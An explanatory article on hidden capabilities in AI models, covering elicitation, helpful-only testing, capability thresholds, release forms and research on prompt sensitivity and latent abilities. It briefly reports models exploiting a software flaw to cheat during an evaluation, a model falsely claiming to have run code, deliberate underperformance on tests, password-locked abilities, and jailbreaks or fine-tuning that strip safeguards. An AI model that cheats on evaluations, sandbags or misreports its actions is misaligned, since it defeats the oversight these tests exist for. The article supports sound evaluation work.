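# Hidden AI Capabilities and the Decision to Release or Certify a Model

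## How AI models are tested and released

A hidden capability is something an AI model can do with the right prompt, tools or further training but does not do in ordinary use. These capabilities matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. That decision rests partly on tests of what the model can do, and a weak test can miss an ability that users or attackers later find. In 2023, AI companies began to publish rules linking test results to release decisions, and governments have since started to write their own rules and testing guidance.

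### The model and what surrounds it

Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system a company builds around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A tester can examine either one, and the results may differ considerably.

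A *prompt* is whatever someone submits to the model, such as a question, a document or an image. Most products also place a *system prompt* before the user's words. It contains standing instructions from the company running the product, and the user usually doesn't see it. The company might use it to have the model answer as a bank's help desk or avoid certain subjects, so the same model can behave quite differently in two products.

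A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random, a process called *sampling*. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. A token with score $z_i$ is drawn with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. If there are two candidates with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 88% of the time at $T = 0.5$. Because of this randomness, a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same prompt.

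Unlike prompts and sampling settings, *fine-tuning* changes a model's weights. It is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task such as legal drafting, or to teach it to refuse harmful requests. But fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

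A *scaffold* is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working in several steps. A language model on its own can write a program but cannot run it to see whether it works. With a scaffold, it can run the program, read the error message and try again. People in the field usually call a model equipped this way an *agent*.

### From task set to score

A capability evaluation measures how well a model does on a given kind of task. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes testing software called Inspect. Its structure is a good guide to how an evaluation runs. The tester supplies a dataset of tasks. A solver, which may be the bare model or the model inside a scaffold, answers each one, and a scorer grades the answers. The scorer can grade multiple-choice questions by comparing letters, while a second model often grades free text.

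One of UK AISI's worked examples is a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle in which the player searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text, the flag. The scaffold runs the model in a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, issues a command and reads the output. The model has a command line, a to-do list and three attempts. Its commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. The scorer then checks whether the model's answer includes the flag, and the final score is the share of puzzles solved.

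The tester chooses nearly everything in that set-up. A clearer prompt, a fourth attempt or one more tool might raise the model's score with no change to its weights. *Elicitation* is the effort to find the choices that bring out a model's best performance, and much of the dispute over hidden capabilities is about how much elicitation a test needs.

Evaluations also differ greatly in how much time and money they take. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Comparing a new model with an older one on automated question sets takes days. If the new model scores consistently lower than one they already judged safe, developers may stop there. Otherwise they can test for a "bottleneck", a skill that experts believe an attacker must have to cause serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures.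 This can take a couple of weeks. The most realistic and expensive method is to simulate much of an attack, for example by having novices work through a sequence of harmless stand-in laboratory steps with and without the model's help.

None of these methods is settled. NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on draft guidance for automated tests. It wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

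### Why testers remove the refusals

A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen scores zero on that question, even if it could have answered correctly. Testers use a *helpful-only version* of the model to distinguish refusal from inability. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes such models as trained to comply with every request, regardless of ethics or harm.

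Even people with few resources can often get past a model's refusals, either by fine-tuning it or with a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to defeat its protections. A score that counts refusals as failures would then understate what those people can obtain. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping versions with reduced restrictions for this reason. Anthropic publishes a system card, a document describing tests and their results, each time it releases a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots taken during training, along with safety-trained snapshots and the final release candidate.

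Testing with the refusals in place is still useful for measuring how well the safeguards work. But a low score on a dangerous task set is hard to interpret without knowing whether the tester measured the safeguards or the model's underlying capabilities. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed companies' safety reports and found that they rarely contain both measurements.

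Both measurements also exclude *propensity*, what a model tends to do when left to itself. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its user wants, because the user may be malicious.

### Thresholds and safeguards

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or an outside rule, requires stronger protections. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found twelve companies with published safety policies when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. The basic form is an if-then commitment, under which the company must put certain safeguards in place if tests show that the model has crossed the threshold.

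Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The safeguards may include refusals, input and output filters, account monitoring, access limits, and protection of the weights against theft. Some companies' policies list the measures that each threshold calls for. Others, according to the Frontier Model Forum, require the company to reassess the risk with the safeguards in place before it can deploy.

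If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous task (an *inability argument*). This argument depends on the test and on a judgment about what the score means, because companies mostly write their thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, for example, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021. No task set measures this directly, so somebody has to decide whether a score of 50% or 70% on a particular set of laboratory questions amounts to it.

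### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. This section uses four broader forms, which are enough to show what a developer can still do after releasing a model.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | It can switch the model off |
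| Selected customers | Partners whom the developer has vetted | It can withdraw access from each of them |
| Public product or programming interface | Anyone who opens an account | It can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | It can stop offering the file, but cannot recall copies |

A programming interface, or API, lets other software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer sees the requests and can respond to misuse, so people call such a release reversible. Withdrawing the model stops further use but does not undo harm that has already happened. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers reversibility helpful mainly against risks that grow gradually, and much less so against sudden, severe harm. The developer also cannot take back answers the model has already given, and others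 can train their own models on them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have made highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model.

Internal use is probably the safest option for preventing misuse by ordinary criminals. But a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's controls, and a model with tools can cause trouble while it is still being tested. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, the company's models exploited an unknown software flaw during an evaluation and moved across systems to get information that helped them cheat.

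A developer cannot reverse the release of downloadable weights, though it can open a closed model at any time. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the magazine Transformer counted thousands of variants on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed the safeguards.

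Because of this asymmetry, some developers release a model in stages, starting with the most restricted form. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners try its model GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Release decisions and certificates

The developer normally decides whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members typically name people who can approve or reject a deployment and who formally accept the remaining risk. These are often not the people who ran the tests, so that the testers face less pressure from the project, but they may all still work for the same company. The newspaper Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much safety testing stays inside the companies, despite calls for independent assessment. *Beyond the Binary*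 (2026) found that safety practices for open models differ widely between developers and between countries.

A *certificate* is a statement by an independent body that a named system met a stated requirement under stated tests. The certifier decides only whether the system passed, while a company deciding on release also weighs the model's usefulness, its own commercial position, the safeguards it can provide and the risk it is willing to accept. A company may release a model that has no certificate, unless the law forbids it, and it may hold back one that has passed every test. A certificate covers only the version and conditions it names. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the original tests may provide very little evidence about the resulting model.

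Certification requires someone to set a requirement and state that a particular system meets it, so independent testing alone is not enough. NIST has started an independent testing programme that measures models on data they have not seen before, beginning with models that handle both images and text, as the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Some proposals would go further than certification and take part of the release decision away from developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, would have regulating bodies administer the levels of access to a model.

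### Model M, an invented example

In this invented example, a developer tests a finished model, M, on a set of hazardous tasks. The developer uses a version that does not refuse, so none of the failures are refusals. M solves 4% of the tasks with a plain prompt, 38% with the best prompts and tools the testers can find, and 61% after fine-tuning. The developer's policy sets the capability threshold at 50%.

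The 4% is the closest of these figures to what an ordinary customer would see. It is a poor guide to what a customer who tries hard could get, and a public product will have some of those customers. The 38% is a better guide to them, but it is only the best result that one team found in the time it had. People keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave some room for this. The gap between 38% and 50% might be enough room for M, or one good scaffold might close it.

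The 61% matters if someone other than the developer can fine-tune M. If the weights are downloadable, anyone with the skill and the computers can. Even if the weights aren't released, some developers sell fine-tuning through an API, and anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune M as freely as if they had downloaded them lawfully.

Tse and colleagues argue that the choice of number should depend on how the model is released. A developer may judge a closed model as the developer intends to run it, with its safeguards working, but must judge an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. Under this rule, M would probably pass as a hosted product and fail as a download, although the weights are identical. The rule is attractive, but it assumes that a closed model stays closed and that its safeguards hold. It also takes the 50% line as given, though a developer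 who expected plain prompts when setting that line may have meant something quite different by it than one who expected fine-tuning.

So which of the three numbers should govern the release of M?

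## What counts as a hidden capability

The right score for Model M depends on how much effort people with access to it can put in, so a definition of capability has to include effort. The field has no agreed definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found that researchers tend to equate a capability with good performance on some type of task, and that they settle conflicting claims informally, by producing surprising failures or explaining away successes.

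### Capability within a budget

Let $m$ stand for a method of using a model on a given kind of task. A method includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning. It has a cost $c(m)$ and a probability of success $p(m)$. The *elicited capability* at a budget $B$ is the highest probability of success that any affordable method reaches:

$$E(B)=\max_{m:\,c(m)\le B} p(m)$$

*Ordinary performance* is the average over the ways in which real users pose the task. If a share $w_i$ of them use method $u_i$, it is

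$$U=\sum_i w_i\,p(u_i)$$

The *elicitation gap* is the difference, $G(B)=E(B)-U$. A model has a hidden capability when $E(B)$ is high enough to matter and $U$ is not.

For M, $U$ is roughly 4%. If the budget covers prompts and tools but no fine-tuning, the best known value of $E(B)$ is 38% and the gap is 34 percentage points. If it also covers fine-tuning, the best known value is 61% and the gap is 57 points. M is therefore below the developer's 50% threshold on the first budget and above it on the second.

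This means that "hidden" and "absent" are both relative to a budget. $E(B)$ can't fall as $B$ grows, because someone with more resources can still use every method available with fewer. A developer who reports that a model "cannot" do something has shown at most that a certain amount of effort failed to elicit it.

The budget is a list of limits, since money can't always buy what a user lacks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. They also differ in access, because a customer can't lawfully fine-tune a closed model at any price if the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning. These differences can have large effects. AISI refers to research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would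 have.

Testers cannot observe $E(B)$ directly, so they estimate it from the best result among the methods they tried. This estimate is usually too low. It can also be too high, because the best of 200 prompts on a set of 50 tasks may have won by luck, so a careful tester reruns that prompt on new tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is only a claim about one test configuration. They audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

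### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what someone is able to do from what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky called these *competence* and *performance* in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They think researchers studying language models are quick to suspect that a model succeeded without the relevant competence, but much slower to suspect that it failed despite having it.

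To test a model's grasp of grammar, a tester can show it the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who found that comparing the probabilities often gives better results. Asking also requires the model to make an explicit judgment about grammar, and a model can fail at that while still tracking grammar well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a model can't answer a psychological test in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

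*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests distinguishing a model's competence, measured by the probabilities it assigns, from its performance, measured by its answers to prompts. This works well for grammar, where researchers can compare the probabilities of two fixed sentences. It would be much harder to apply to breaking into a computer network, because too many sequences of actions might succeed for anyone to list them in advance.

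The main objection to using the distinction for AI is that competence means knowledge, which only humans and perhaps some animals have. Millière and Rathkopf instead define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This answers the objection but sets no limit on what counts as ideal. Anyone could excuse any failure by supposing that conditions were not ideal, so no test could show that a model lacks a competence. Setting a budget $B$ solves this problem because $E(B)$ includes only conditions that somebody can bring about within that budget. If a thorough search of those conditions finds no success, that is evidence that the model can't do the task within the budget.

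### What it means for a model to "try"

As it stands, $E(B)$ counts every correct answer as a success, including those that involve no ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a user who instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57 without adding the numbers. A search for the highest-scoring prompt could easily find prompts like this.

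The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a *conditional analysis*. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". In the full version, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, under which an output reliably succeeds if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. They use "trying" as a label for that explanation and don't assume that the model has a will.

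Their test counts an output as an attempt at the task if it changes when the tester alters something relevant and stays the same when the tester alters something irrelevant. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The instruction to output 57 fails the test because the answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. An instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails because the answer varies even when the sum doesn't.

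To evaluate a model, the tester runs many versions of the task under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts at the task, and checks how often the rest succeed. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. If the tester has to discard nearly all the outputs, the evidence is weak. Harding and Sharadin also let the required reliability vary with the stakes, since even one situation in which a model produces hate speech, for example, may be a concern.

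The best-known objection concerns cases where trying is impossible. If refusal training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever get a model to attempt a harmful task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training had removed the ability. Philosophers raised the same problem for human abilities in the 1960s. A person with a phobia of red sweets can't bring herself to try to pick one up, though she would succeed if she tried. As a possible amendment, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a reasonable probability of producing it.

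For release decisions, the answer is simpler and depends on the budget. If no method within the budget produces an attempt, $E(B)$ is close to zero, whatever the model would do if it tried. If the budget includes fine-tuning, which can remove refusals, $E(B)$ may be high. Harding and Sharadin's test is still useful as a filter, so that $p(m)$ counts only successes that come from attempts. The test is limited for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input is relevant, so the tester has no irrelevant change to try.

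### Elicited or taught

With a large enough budget, someone could train M extensively on the hazardous tasks. A high score would then show that the training worked, but little about what M could do before. The methods in $E(B)$ must therefore bring out an ability M already has. Fine-tuning can do this, but it can also teach a new ability, and scores alone don't show which happened. Two models might both score zero before fine-tuning and 60% after it, even if only one of them had the ability beforehand.

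Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two by measuring how much information the model has to absorb from the training examples. Before the model trains on an example, they record how badly it predicts the correct answer. If it gives that answer a probability $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one eighth costs 3. The model then trains on the example and moves to the next. At the end they measure the average loss of the finished model on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$, and add up how far each earlier loss exceeded it:

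$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before training on it, and EDL stands for *excess description length*. Suppose two models both begin with a loss of 3 bits per answer and end at 0.5 bits. One drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its EDL is 2.5 bits. The other stays at 3 bits for 100 examples before it drops, so its EDL is 250 bits. The model with the smaller EDL probably had the ability already.

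A single example can be enough to elicit a capability because the model may be uncertain only about which task it faces. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One worked example rules out all but one of these readings. Teaching usually takes more examples because they have to cover every part of the skill. If a task involves ten equally common concepts and the examples arrive at random, it takes about 29 examples on average for every concept to appear at least once. This difference also affects the EDL per example, which falls steadily in elicitation as the training set grows but may rise first in teaching.

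The experiments fit this account fairly well. Donoway's earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Donoway and colleagues also report first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication, and then fine-tuning it on a related task. With the skill already in place, the fine-tuning looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters put the ability there themselves.

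The method has several weaknesses. EDL depends on the training procedure, so comparisons are fair only if the procedure stays the same. Part of any early improvement may come from learning the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their theory covers only fine-tuning on examples with known answers, not reinforcement learning. The language models they list have at most 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how sharp the division would be in the largest commercial models.

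The difference between eliciting a dangerous ability and teaching it matters for a release decision, even when both take an attacker the same effort, because it helps predict what else could happen. *Bits That Count*, a companion paper on the experiments, argues that a model that already has a dangerous ability poses a very different risk from one that lacks it. If the ability is already there, an easier way to elicit it may exist, such as a prompt that nobody has tried yet. An attacker who has to supply the knowledge faces a higher barrier, which is also easier to estimate.

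### Propensity, refusal and borrowed ability

A model's *propensities* can be hidden too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. The paper's ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, although other researchers had used a very large search to find prompts that trigger it. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

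Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters in a small add-on. For false claims about code, the model reached 64% of the score it got when they trained the whole add-on, but for the other two behaviours it reached 0%. The model can surely write an angry sentence, so the difference lies in tendency rather than ability. A capability threshold would miss this difference because the model can produce all three behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

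A refusal hides a capability only if the model can do the task when it doesn't refuse. Testers use helpful-only versions of the model to check this. Harding and Sharadin imagine a related case, in which a content filter outside the model blocks every harmful output. The product as a whole then lacks the harmful ability, but the model still has it, as does anyone who obtains the model without the filter.

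Some abilities belong to a model's tools rather than to the model. If a model passes every sum to a calculator, the calculator does the arithmetic and the model only decides to use it. Harding and Sharadin treat the model as the core mathematical function and the software around it as background, but they accept that a complex scaffold can amount to a new model. For a release decision, there is a more practical approach. If users can attach a tool cheaply, the developer should attribute the ability to the model and tool together, and name the tool. The budget must then include the cost of the tool, because a model that succeeds only with a specialist laboratory database is of little use to someone who can't access it.

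A prompt can also supply the ability, by containing knowledge that the user would otherwise need from the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers a way to measure this. The paper defines *natural capability* as the success rate on a step of a task when the model gets no help with the earlier steps, and *intrinsic capability* as the success rate when the tester supplies the correct results of those steps. If a model scored 5% without help and 70% with it, the 70% would measure its performance on that step alone, and the 5% would be closer to what the model can do by itself.

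### Why capabilities stay hidden

Prompt wording is the most familiar reason a capability stays hidden. An earlier study found that people were better than language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf report that when the researcher Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Harding and Sharadin interpret such examples as getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas they think asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

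Refusal training is another cause of hidden capabilities. Fine-tuning and jailbreaks defeat it easily, which suggests that it usually leaves the underlying ability in place. Harding and Sharadin describe refusal training as making the model less likely to try. They add that it changes the model little compared with earlier training and that common methods penalise large departures from the original model.

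Missing tools can hide an ability when a task includes a step that the model does badly without them. Lewis and Mitchell tested models on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet and took the drop in performance as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do poorly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf agree with the reply. A model that needs code to count may still be good at analogies, so judging whether it has a hidden capability depends on naming that capability correctly.

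Too little computation per answer has a similar effect. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can do less work when it must answer immediately than when it writes out intermediate steps first. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, by naming what was too big. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks", although its weights and the question were the same.

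A model may also deliberately underperform on a test and so score low even when the tester supplies good prompts, tools and plenty of computation.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a model writes a program that exploits a certain software flaw once in 10,000 attempts, and a script can check each attempt almost for free. At one cent per attempt, a working program costs about $100 on average. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability by the probability of success on a task and sets a minimum level to exclude lucky guesses. That minimum is reasonable for studying how training changes a model, but a user who can check answers needs only one success, so this is a hidden capability for anyone with the script and a few hundred dollars. The success rate does have to be higher than blind guessing would give, which rules out a model that finds a four-digit code once in 10,000 attempts.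 And if each check took a month in a laboratory, the 10,000 answers would be almost worthless. Before release, the developer should therefore find out how much time and money an attacker would need to check answers. The developer can limit the number of attempts on a hosted model, but not on downloaded weights.

When a prompt contains most of the solution, a model's success doesn't show a hidden capability for the whole task. If a tester gives a model nine of the ten steps of a procedure and it completes the tenth, the test shows only that the model can do the tenth step. Someone had to know the other nine to write the prompt, and that knowledge should be counted in the budget. General advice, such as an instruction to plan first and check the result, is different because a person who knows nothing about the subject could write it. The developer should ask whether the people it is worried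 about could write the prompt themselves. A novice may be unable to, but an expert who is stuck on the tenth step might be able to, and would then get the help they were missing.

Suppose a model can do a task only after fine-tuning on fifty examples. The small number suggests that training elicited an existing capability, but the examples could also have taught the model fifty facts it lacked. The tester should try the fine-tuned model on problems that need different facts and look different from the examples. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) calls an existing capability *strongly relevant* to a new task if a little fine-tuning makes it work across the full range of inputs, and *weakly relevant* if it works only on some of them, for instance because the model has found a shortcut. If the fine-tuned model succeeds on a broad range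 of these problems, the task counts as a hidden capability for everyone who can fine-tune the model, and this should count fully against releasing the weights or selling fine-tuning. If the developer keeps the model closed and offers no fine-tuning, ordinary customers can't unlock the capability this way, but the result is a strong reason to keep looking for a prompt that unlocks it.

*Success in one language only.* Suppose a model does a harmful task 90% of the time in one language and never in any other, and 2% of the users who pose the task write in that language. Ordinary performance is then 1.8%, about 88 points below what the model can do. People who speak the language see the ability every day, but the average hides it. Almost anyone can reach it with a translation program and very little effort, so this is a clear case of a hidden capability, and the developer should treat the model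 as having the ability for all its users. The remedy depends on the cause. If the model's refusals fail in that language, better refusal training may help. But if the model has the relevant knowledge only in that language, refusals were never what prevented it from doing the task in English.

A model may show an ability only after it receives a password. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues trained such models to compare elicitation techniques. Someone who has the password can use the ability immediately, while someone who has to guess a long one may never reach it by prompting. The same ability can therefore be hidden from one person and not from another with equal skill and money. A developer that knows about the password should judge the model as if users had it, since passwords leak. A developer that doesn't know about it can't rely on low scores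 from prompts alone, because fine-tuning might reveal the ability without the password, and anyone who downloads the weights can try that.

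## What changing the prompt reveals and what it misses

Changing the prompt is usually the easiest way to look for a hidden capability, and it works on both closed and open models. In a *prompt-sensitive probe*, the tester systematically poses the same task in many wordings or formats and looks for those under which the model succeeds. Such probes can raise a score a great deal, as can changes to the software around the model. But experiments on models with a deliberately planted ability show that a long search with prompts can miss what a single training example brings out.

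### Formatting alone

Researchers often show a model a few solved examples before the real question, and they format these examples in different ways. One researcher might write "Passage:" before each text and "Answer:" before each answer, while another puts the labels in capitals or starts a new line where the first used a space. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices matter. They wrote rules that generate many layouts of a prompt without changing its meaning.

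One study of prompt layout tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly chosen layouts for each task. The median *spread*, the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst, was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. The largest spread was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Using larger models or adding examples to the prompt did not eliminate the spread.

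Testing every layout on every question would be expensive, so Sclar and colleagues use a program that chooses which layouts to test. It keeps an estimate of each layout's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a plausible accuracy for every layout, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates the estimate. It spends half its budget finding the best layout and half finding the worst. With GPT-3.5, they searched 320 layouts for less than $10 per task on average. The median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

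These results come from models that are now several generations old. They are also easy to misread, because the spread compares the best layout with the worst, while the elicitation gap compares the best method with what users ordinarily get. If nine layouts score 70% and a tenth scores 20%, the spread is 50 points. But a user who picks a layout at random gets 65% on average, only 5 points below the best. In that case little of the model's ability is hidden, and the large spread comes from the one layout that impairs it.

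More important for testers today, a good layout for one model may be a poor one for another. When either Llama 2 model (13 billion or 70 billion parameters) beat the other by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least 2 points under a different layout. If newer models behave similarly, testers can't assume that the best prompt for last year's model will also be the best for a new one.

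### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Some of these differences may come mostly from how answers are scored rather than from the model. A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise, for example by writing out the correct option when the program expects its letter. Another common method ignores the written answer and checks which option the model assigns the highest probability. Sclar and colleagues used this method for most of their results.

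In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these scoring methods cause much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. They scored the answers with the conventional method, where one existed, and again with another language model as judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and used it to check whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer.

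On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below, Google's Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template. Using the judge cut the standard deviation from 28 percentage points to half a point. It also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A different judge model gave nearly the same results. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, scores varied little between templates under either method, which shows that a better scoring program can remove the problem without a judge model.

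So the 2023 spreads probably overstate how much layout affected what the models could do. But Hua and colleagues' data show more sensitivity to the template than their title suggests. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions, and on only 52% for GPQA Diamond.

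An average score can stay flat while this happens. Suppose a model solves questions 1 to 70 out of 100 with one prompt and questions 31 to 100 with another. It scores 70% with each, but someone who tries both prompts and can recognise a correct answer can get all 100. A tester looking for hidden capabilities should therefore record results question by question. Some of the changes on GPQA Diamond may come from lucky guesses, since its questions are multiple-choice. The tester can check by asking again with the options reordered.

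When a model is used as a judge, its verdicts can also depend on how its prompt is worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) makes this point and argues that researchers should measure that sensitivity. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose the better of two responses to each of ten questions, under two prompts that meant the same thing. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini on seven, but ten questions are far too few to estimate a rate. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the easier task of comparing a response with a known correct answer, and their human annotators largely agreed with the judge. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious concern for open-ended tasks, such as assessing a plan for an experiment, where there is no answer key.

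Hua and colleagues also varied only the wording and format of the request. Their templates didn't include tools or extra attempts, so the study can't show how much those would have helped.

### An ability that plain prompts reach late or never

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tracked an ability as it developed during training and checked at each stage whether prompts could elicit it. They used small models that generate images of simple shapes. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers tested whether a model could produce a small blue circle, a combination it had never seen.

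They asked for it in three ways. The first was the ordinary prompt, a set of numbers describing the size and colour. The second, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the colour, for example by raising the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green. The third was *steering*, which means changing the numbers inside the model while it is working, in this case by adding the component that stands for "blue".

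Overprompting and steering produced small blue circles reliably from about 6,000 training steps. The ordinary prompt worked in some runs after about 8,000 steps and never worked in others. None of the three methods worked before about 6,000 steps. Overprompting and steering succeeded only once the model had learned to treat size and colour separately, which suggests that they weren't simply forcing the right picture out of any model.

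Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that interprets the prompt and put it into earlier versions. These could then produce the image from an ordinary prompt, starting at roughly the stage when the other two methods began to work. The model seems to have learned to draw the shape first and to connect the request with that ability later, which helps explain the delay.

The results were similar with photographs of celebrities. Even after 2 million training steps, ordinary prompts failed to produce women wearing hats, the combination being tested. Steering did produce them, and its accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps.

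This experiment also predates 2025, and it used small image models with a few clearly separate concepts. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to generative models in general. The study still shows that a model can have an ability that no ordinary prompt reaches. It also shows why the budget has to specify access. Overprompting requires control only over the input, which a customer may have, while steering requires access to the model's internals, which the customer of a closed model lacks.

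### Two scores for one model on one day

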